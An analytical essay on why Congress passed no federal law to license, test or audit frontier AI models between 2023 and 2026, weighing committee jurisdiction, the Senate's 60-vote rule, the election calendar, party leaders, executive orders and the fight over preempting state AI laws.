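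Amodei outlined the next round of legislation in his November essay. He asked for laws on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and the overall pace of frontier development, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These proposals go far beyond what he asked of the Senate in 2023, and would require Congress to regulate development inside the lab as well as the release of finished models.

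Senators can also work with the administration before the new Congress begins. Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to the head of the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Democrats will need Trump's cooperation because he can veto whatever they pass in 2027. They can at least remind him that the joint commitment he signed in September allowed for its promises to become law.

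## Why no federal bill became law

No bill to license, test or audit frontier models got a floor vote in either chamber between 2023 and early December 2026. This makes the failures hard to explain. The official record looks the same whether a bill stayed in committee because of a hostile chairman, a crowded calendar or indifference. A lost vote would have shown who opposed the bill, and its supporters would usually have heard why.

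The likely causes are Senate procedure, the choices of party leaders, presidents who acted without Congress, and a dispute over state laws. Each should have affected particular bills differently. For example, if the 60-vote rule was the main obstacle, an AI proposal that needed only a simple majority should have done better, and Congress tried one in 2025.

### Hawley's bill in Cruz's committee

Blumenthal and Hawley wrote their 2023 framework while leading a Judiciary subcommittee. They could call almost any witness, but they could not approve bills under the Commerce Committee's jurisdiction. Even their Section 230 bill had gone to Commerce, because it amended a communications law.

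Their evaluation bill, S.2938, also went to the Commerce Committee. In June 2026 the bill-tracking website Legisletter still showed no action since the referral on 29 September 2025. The bill had two cosponsors, Blumenthal and Blackburn. Hawley did not sit on the committee, and Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members, 15 of them Republicans, to sign on.

Hawley was not on the committee, so he could not bargain with its chairman, Cruz, over other bills or offer his text as an amendment when the committee took up a similar bill. He had to persuade Cruz, who had called the existential dangers theoretical and had introduced his own bill to waive federal rules earlier the same month.

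The committee therefore largely explains why S.2938 stopped where it did, but it explains much less about the other bills. Thune, Klobuchar, Cantwell and Young all sat on Commerce, which Cantwell then chaired, and the committee approved both of their bills in July 2024, but the bills died at the next stage. The AI LEAD Act went to Judiciary, where Durbin was the senior Democrat and Hawley was a member, and it had not become law either.

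Committee jurisdiction can only have hurt the licensing framework indirectly, because Blumenthal and Hawley never introduced a licensing bill that could be referred to a committee. They may have expected such a bill to go to a committee they did not control. But Cantwell, who chaired that committee in 2023, did not oppose AI legislation.

### Sixty votes and single objections

The 60-vote rule never formally stopped a frontier AI bill, because no leader brought one to a vote on ending debate. If the rule mattered, it was by discouraging leaders from bringing up a bill at all. Opponents can force the Senate to vote on ending debate twice, once on taking up a bill and again on passing it. Each time, there is a waiting period and then up to 30 hours of further debate. A contested bill can easily take a week, and no majority leader wants to give that much time to a bill he expects to lose.

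Still, technology bills could get 60 votes. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal had written with Blackburn, by 91 votes to 3 on 30 July 2024, the day before Commerce approved the two AI bills. The House, which has no 60-vote rule, did not pass it.

The proposal that needed only a simple majority was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. House Republicans put it in the 2025 budget bill, which Senate rules protect from a filibuster, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The vote shows that an AI proposal can fail in the Senate even without the 60-vote rule. It does not show how a safety bill would fare with a lower threshold, because the moratorium would have restrained regulators instead of companies.

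Objections by single senators were more visible. Cruz objected to the Section 230 bill in December 2023, Paul to Kennedy's kill switch bill in September 2026, and Cruz to Warner's safety board bill 13 days later. These objections only stopped the bills from passing by unanimous consent. The majority leader could still have scheduled ordinary floor consideration of any of them, and none had been through a committee.

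Warner told the Senate that he had "not talked to a single member on either side" who thought Congress didn't need to act, according to Roll Call. Cruz then objected to the bill. Both men may have described the Senate accurately. A senator gives up nothing by agreeing that Congress should act, but Warner's bill would have given specific powers to a specific department.

### The election calendar

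The approaching midterms explain much of what happened in the autumn of 2026. When the Associated Press asked lawmakers for their views in mid-September, Senator Rick Scott listed Congress's unfinished business, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Stanciuc also quotes Warner as saying that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026), but he sent members home. In the Senate's last week before the election, the only AI measure with a plausible chance was a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). A vote on data centres and energy costs failed on 30 September.

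Most hopes then moved to the lame-duck session. *GOP's lost week* (Nichols, 2026) listed what the Senate had to do when it returned: fund the government, pass the annual defence bill, renew a surveillance law and pass the farm bill. AI guardrails were on a second list of things it might do. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described AI bills still in committee while members previewed their plans for the next Congress.

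But the election calendar cannot explain the earlier failures. There was no national election in 2023, or in 2025, when the Senate received S.2938, and the committee had more than eight months to act on that bill before the summer of 2026.

An election should also have made a popular bill more attractive. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Lawmakers can usually make time for a bill with that much support if they agree on what it should say, but Republicans had not decided what to do in the little time they had. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that the group did not discuss AI regulation in depth even at its weekly policy lunch on 15 September, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown.

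### Schumer's forums

Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, controlled the Senate floor as majority leader until January 2025. He gave AI more attention than most leaders give any technology, but he chose to start with private teaching sessions instead of a bill.

Schumer held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. The first took place the day after Smith's testimony on licensing, and the guests included Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang. Schumer asked everyone in the room whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and by his account they all raised their hands. He also addressed the executives' gravest warnings, with a forum on "doomsday scenarios" on the last day. Hawley disliked the arrangement because the companies were advising senators behind closed doors.

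Nobody in the show of hands had to say which rule they would accept, and much of the praise at the May hearing had the same weakness. Altman could raise his hand for a licensing agency, Huang for light rules on particular uses, and Zuckerberg for something else.

In May 2024 Schumer, Rounds, Young and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, published a roadmap for AI policy. They wanted Congress to work up to spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research. On regulation, they mostly asked existing committees to write separate bills. They did not propose a licensing agency, and they asked committees to work out when the law should require tests before release, which Altman had proposed a year earlier.

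There is a reasonable case for Schumer's decision to divide the work among committees. Kennedy was probably right in 2023 that the Senate was not ready to write a well-designed bill, and using the committees drew on what expertise it had. A single large AI bill would have given opponents of any part a reason to vote against the whole, and it would also have had to pass a Republican House. House leaders made a similar choice, setting up a task force under Obernolte and Lieu that published its own long report in December 2024.

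Schumer's approach is harder to defend after 31 July 2024. By then the committees had done what he asked, and two bipartisan AI bills were ready for the floor. He had five months left as majority leader but did not bring either bill to a vote. Floor time for technology bills was scarce, but he had just found some for the Kids Online Safety Act.

Schumer's choices are therefore a good explanation for why the Senate held no vote in 2024, but a law might not have followed even if he had chosen differently. His choices only partly explain why licensing failed, because neither of the two pending bills would have required a licence.

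### Republican leaders and the White House

Republicans controlled both chambers from January 2025. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that House Speaker Johnson had "largely deferred to the White House", which led the opposition to stricter rules. This best explains the House's inaction that autumn. A Speaker can usually prevent a vote he does not want, and Johnson, who preferred self-regulation, said publicly that he did not expect Congress to take the lead.

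The Senate was less deferential. Thune said the threats were real and he wanted to "codify" some protections, and he met Amodei in his office the night before the White House lunch. Senator John Hoeven, a North Dakota Republican, wanted "the strength of statute and law and regulation". Kennedy told Axios he trusted the leading AI companies "like a rest-stop bathroom". But two other Republicans disagreed. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin did not expect Congress to find the right solution, and Scott thought the companies ultimately had to do the right thing themselves.

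Refusal by Senate leaders does not seem to be the only reason the Senate failed to act. Thune, the majority leader, was helping to write a safety bill, but on 15 September even he was unsure whether it would get "any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, saw no solution that was ready for a vote. Two weeks later the talks had stopped. Cruz said, "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," and added that this frustrated him (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

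Trump's opposition still mattered to the talks, because senators have less reason to make painful compromises over a bill's text when they know the Speaker may not take it up and the president may veto it. But Trump's opposition doesn't explain why no bill became law in 2023 and 2024, when President Biden was asking Congress to legislate.

### Presidents acting without Congress

Biden and Trump both used voluntary promises and executive orders, which might have eased the pressure on Congress by making the problem seem dealt with.

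Biden's White House announced commitments from seven companies, including safety testing, on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined on 12 September, while Nvidia's chief scientist was testifying about the licensing framework. The companies said in the text of the commitments that they intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues.

The first announcement did not visibly ease senators' concerns. Four days later, Blumenthal was talking about human extinction and the need for a regulator, and in September he and Hawley published their framework.

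The executive order of October 2023 had more force, since it used a Cold War production law to make developers report their largest training runs. When Biden signed it, he said Congress still needed to act. The order also encouraged some later legislation. Cantwell and Young's bill built on the AI Safety Institute, which was set up days after the order, and Romney's group borrowed the order's compute threshold.

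Events after Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 give little support to the idea that the order had been the obstacle to a federal law. If it had been holding back demand for one, demand should have increased after the revocation. Blumenthal and Hawley waited eight months to introduce their evaluation bill, and the AI measure that got furthest in the meantime was the moratorium on state laws. The comparison is rough because the president and the Senate majority also changed in January 2025.

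Trump signed his own order in June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, treats the two actions together as licensing in practice. If that is right, the executive branch gave itself a version of the power Altman described in 2023, without a statute, published standards or an independent agency.

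Asked to compare this arrangement with his own bill, Hawley told Roll Call it was good that the administration was doing some testing "informally", but he wanted "a little more process around it" so that it would continue. Warner's bill would have required access 45 days before release, compared with a maximum of 30 under the voluntary arrangement, and a later president could not have cancelled that requirement with a signature.

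The accord of 29 September produced the same division. Trump called it "morally binding", conceding that it was not legally binding. Thune thought it was a step in the right direction but kept talking about a law, while Johnson praised it and did not promise a bill. Executive action seems to have given leaders who already preferred not to legislate a justification for not doing so, and to have changed few minds among those who wanted a law.

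### State laws as the price of a federal bill

Much of the industry and most Republican leaders wanted any federal standard to replace rules in states such as California and New York. Democrats and safety groups feared that a weak federal law would undo years of work in those states.

The Senate's 60-vote threshold makes the bargain harder. With 53 Republicans, a bill needs seven Democrats if every Republican supports it. If ten Republicans refuse to vote for any compulsory safety standards, it needs 17 Democrats. Those Democrats will ask for stricter standards or a narrower override, and each concession to them may lose another Republican.

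Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, had already helped stop a technology bill in Congress. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a national privacy law by 53 votes to 2. The bill never reached the floor, partly because Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected that it did not guarantee the protections her state's law gave. In 2023 Axios cited Congress's failure to pass a privacy law as a warning about AI.

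In May 2025 the House passed its budget bill, which included the ten-year moratorium, by a single vote. Budget bills escape the filibuster only if their provisions affect federal spending or revenue, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. He then agreed with Blackburn to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn's state, Tennessee, has a voice and likeness law to protect its musicians.

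Blackburn withdrew from the deal after a day or so and moved to strike the whole provision. In the early hours of 1 July, 99 senators, including Cruz, voted to strike it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

The near-unanimous vote against the moratorium is better evidence of opposition to that particular proposal than of support for state regulation. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little reason to go on record for a measure that was going to fail. The moratorium would also have stopped states from enforcing their rules without putting a federal safety standard in their place, so senators who might have given up state laws in exchange for a strong national standard were not offered one.

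*The executive order.* Republican leaders next tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December 2025. On 11 December Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also put some states' broadband money at risk and directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules while sparing some, such as those on child safety.

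An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to convince judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute, and there was no federal statute on frontier models. The order may have made states more cautious, but only Congress could provide a dependable national rule.

Unlike the moratorium, Obernolte and Trahan's House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for only three years and created federal duties at the same time. A commission of House Democrats, led by Lieu, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, rejected it on the day of its release, saying it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union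 opposed the draft's override of state laws.

The draft did not satisfy Republicans either. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, supported overriding "bad local policies", but said he would look to the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than Obernolte, for a bill. Trahan could not get the votes even though she had accepted the compromise.

Other House Democrats wanted to keep the stricter state laws. Their GUARDRAILS Act, introduced in March 2026, would undo Trump's December order and leave states free to regulate. The bill went to two House committees, and its Senate version went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A federal law could also set a minimum and let states go further, as many environmental laws do. Safety groups could readily accept such a law, but companies would still face the differing state rules they wanted Congress to remove.

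The Senate negotiators on the Commerce bill also proposed to override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that developers would owe a duty of care in return, and that the senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, was not part of the talks. She opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, and she wanted independent testing.

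The senators were arguing over who would run the tests as well as over preemption, so preemption alone doesn't explain what stopped this bill. The two disputes are closely connected because a Democrat can defend giving up California's law much more easily in return for government testing than for testing by the companies themselves.

The dispute over preemption does not explain why bills failed in 2023 and 2024. No state had a frontier-model law then, and Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would have let state attorneys general help enforce it. Preemption became the central problem only as states began to legislate. With each new state law, companies were willing to concede more to have it preempted, and its supporters demanded more in return.

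### A law that passed

The Take It Down Act shows that Congress could pass an AI law in these years. The Senate approved it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May. The frontier bills were before the same Senate, and Paul and Cruz later used the unanimous consent procedure to stop Kennedy and Warner.

The harm was narrow and easy to recognise. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, was 14 when a classmate made fake nude pictures of her and spread them online. Cruz could tell colleagues exactly what had happened to her and explain that the bill would make platforms remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. No AI system has yet escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, so senators have no comparable victim to meet.

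Identifiable victims were not enough to get a bill passed. The Kids Online Safety Act had grieving parents behind it and 91 votes in the Senate but did not become law, and neither did the AI LEAD Act, which grew out of the deaths of teenagers. These bills would have imposed a broad duty on companies or made them liable for damages, whereas the Take It Down Act, which did become law, required platforms to delete particular images. Large technology companies and the first lady, Melania Trump, supported it. Its main sponsor chaired the committee that handled it, and Congress could pass it without deciding what would happen to state laws on frontier models. It had all these advantages at once, so it is unclear which of them was decisive.

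Even this bill needed two attempts. The Senate first passed it in December 2024. House leaders then included it in a year-end spending package, which collapsed after Musk and Trump attacked it for unrelated reasons. The bill expired when that Congress ended, and its sponsors reintroduced it in January.

California and New York both enacted laws on frontier models, while Congress enacted none. Their legislatures pass ordinary bills by a simple majority, and Democrats held large majorities in both states, so sponsors did not need votes from the minority party, as they would in the US Senate. The industry also had no local laws that it wanted the states to override.

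Strict AI bills failed even in California and New York, where conditions were nearly ideal. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York removed the RAISE Act's ban on releasing dangerous models before the act took effect. The requirements that survived in both states were mainly to publish safety plans and report incidents. The US Senate's 60-vote rule cannot have caused these outcomes, since it does not apply to state legislatures. Bills that let officials keep a model off the market seem hard to enact anywhere in the United States, while disclosure laws are hard to enact mainly in Congress.

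### How far the explanations reach

In 2023 and 2024, no federal bill became law mostly because of choices by individual politicians. Blumenthal and Hawley did not turn their framework into a licensing bill. Schumer preferred forums and a roadmap, and then did not hold a vote on two bills that committees had finished. The Republican House would have been another obstacle, though nobody tested how large. Preemption of state laws hardly mattered yet, and Biden's executive order probably helped the people drafting bills more than it hindered them.

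From 2025 on, the dispute over state laws was the biggest single reason no federal bill became law, because it divided people who all said they wanted a federal standard. Johnson's deference to Trump was a separate obstacle in the House, and probably enough on its own to stop a bill there. Committee jurisdiction explains why S.2938 waited so long, and the election explains why no bill passed in the weeks after Amodei's essay. The Senate's 60-vote rule contributed to much of this, because it made disagreements within and between the parties a reason not to hold a vote at all.

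Several of these conditions change in January 2027, when Democrats take over Congress. Cantwell is next in line to chair the Commerce Committee, and Johnson will no longer decide what the House votes on. If leadership and committee control were the main obstacles, a testing bill should reach the floor of at least one chamber fairly soon. The 60-vote rule, the veto and the state laws will remain. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterms not to end the patchwork of state laws, but thinks they could bring a federal standard. A standard that left the patchwork in place would need Republican senators to give up the condition Cruz has insisted on since 2025.
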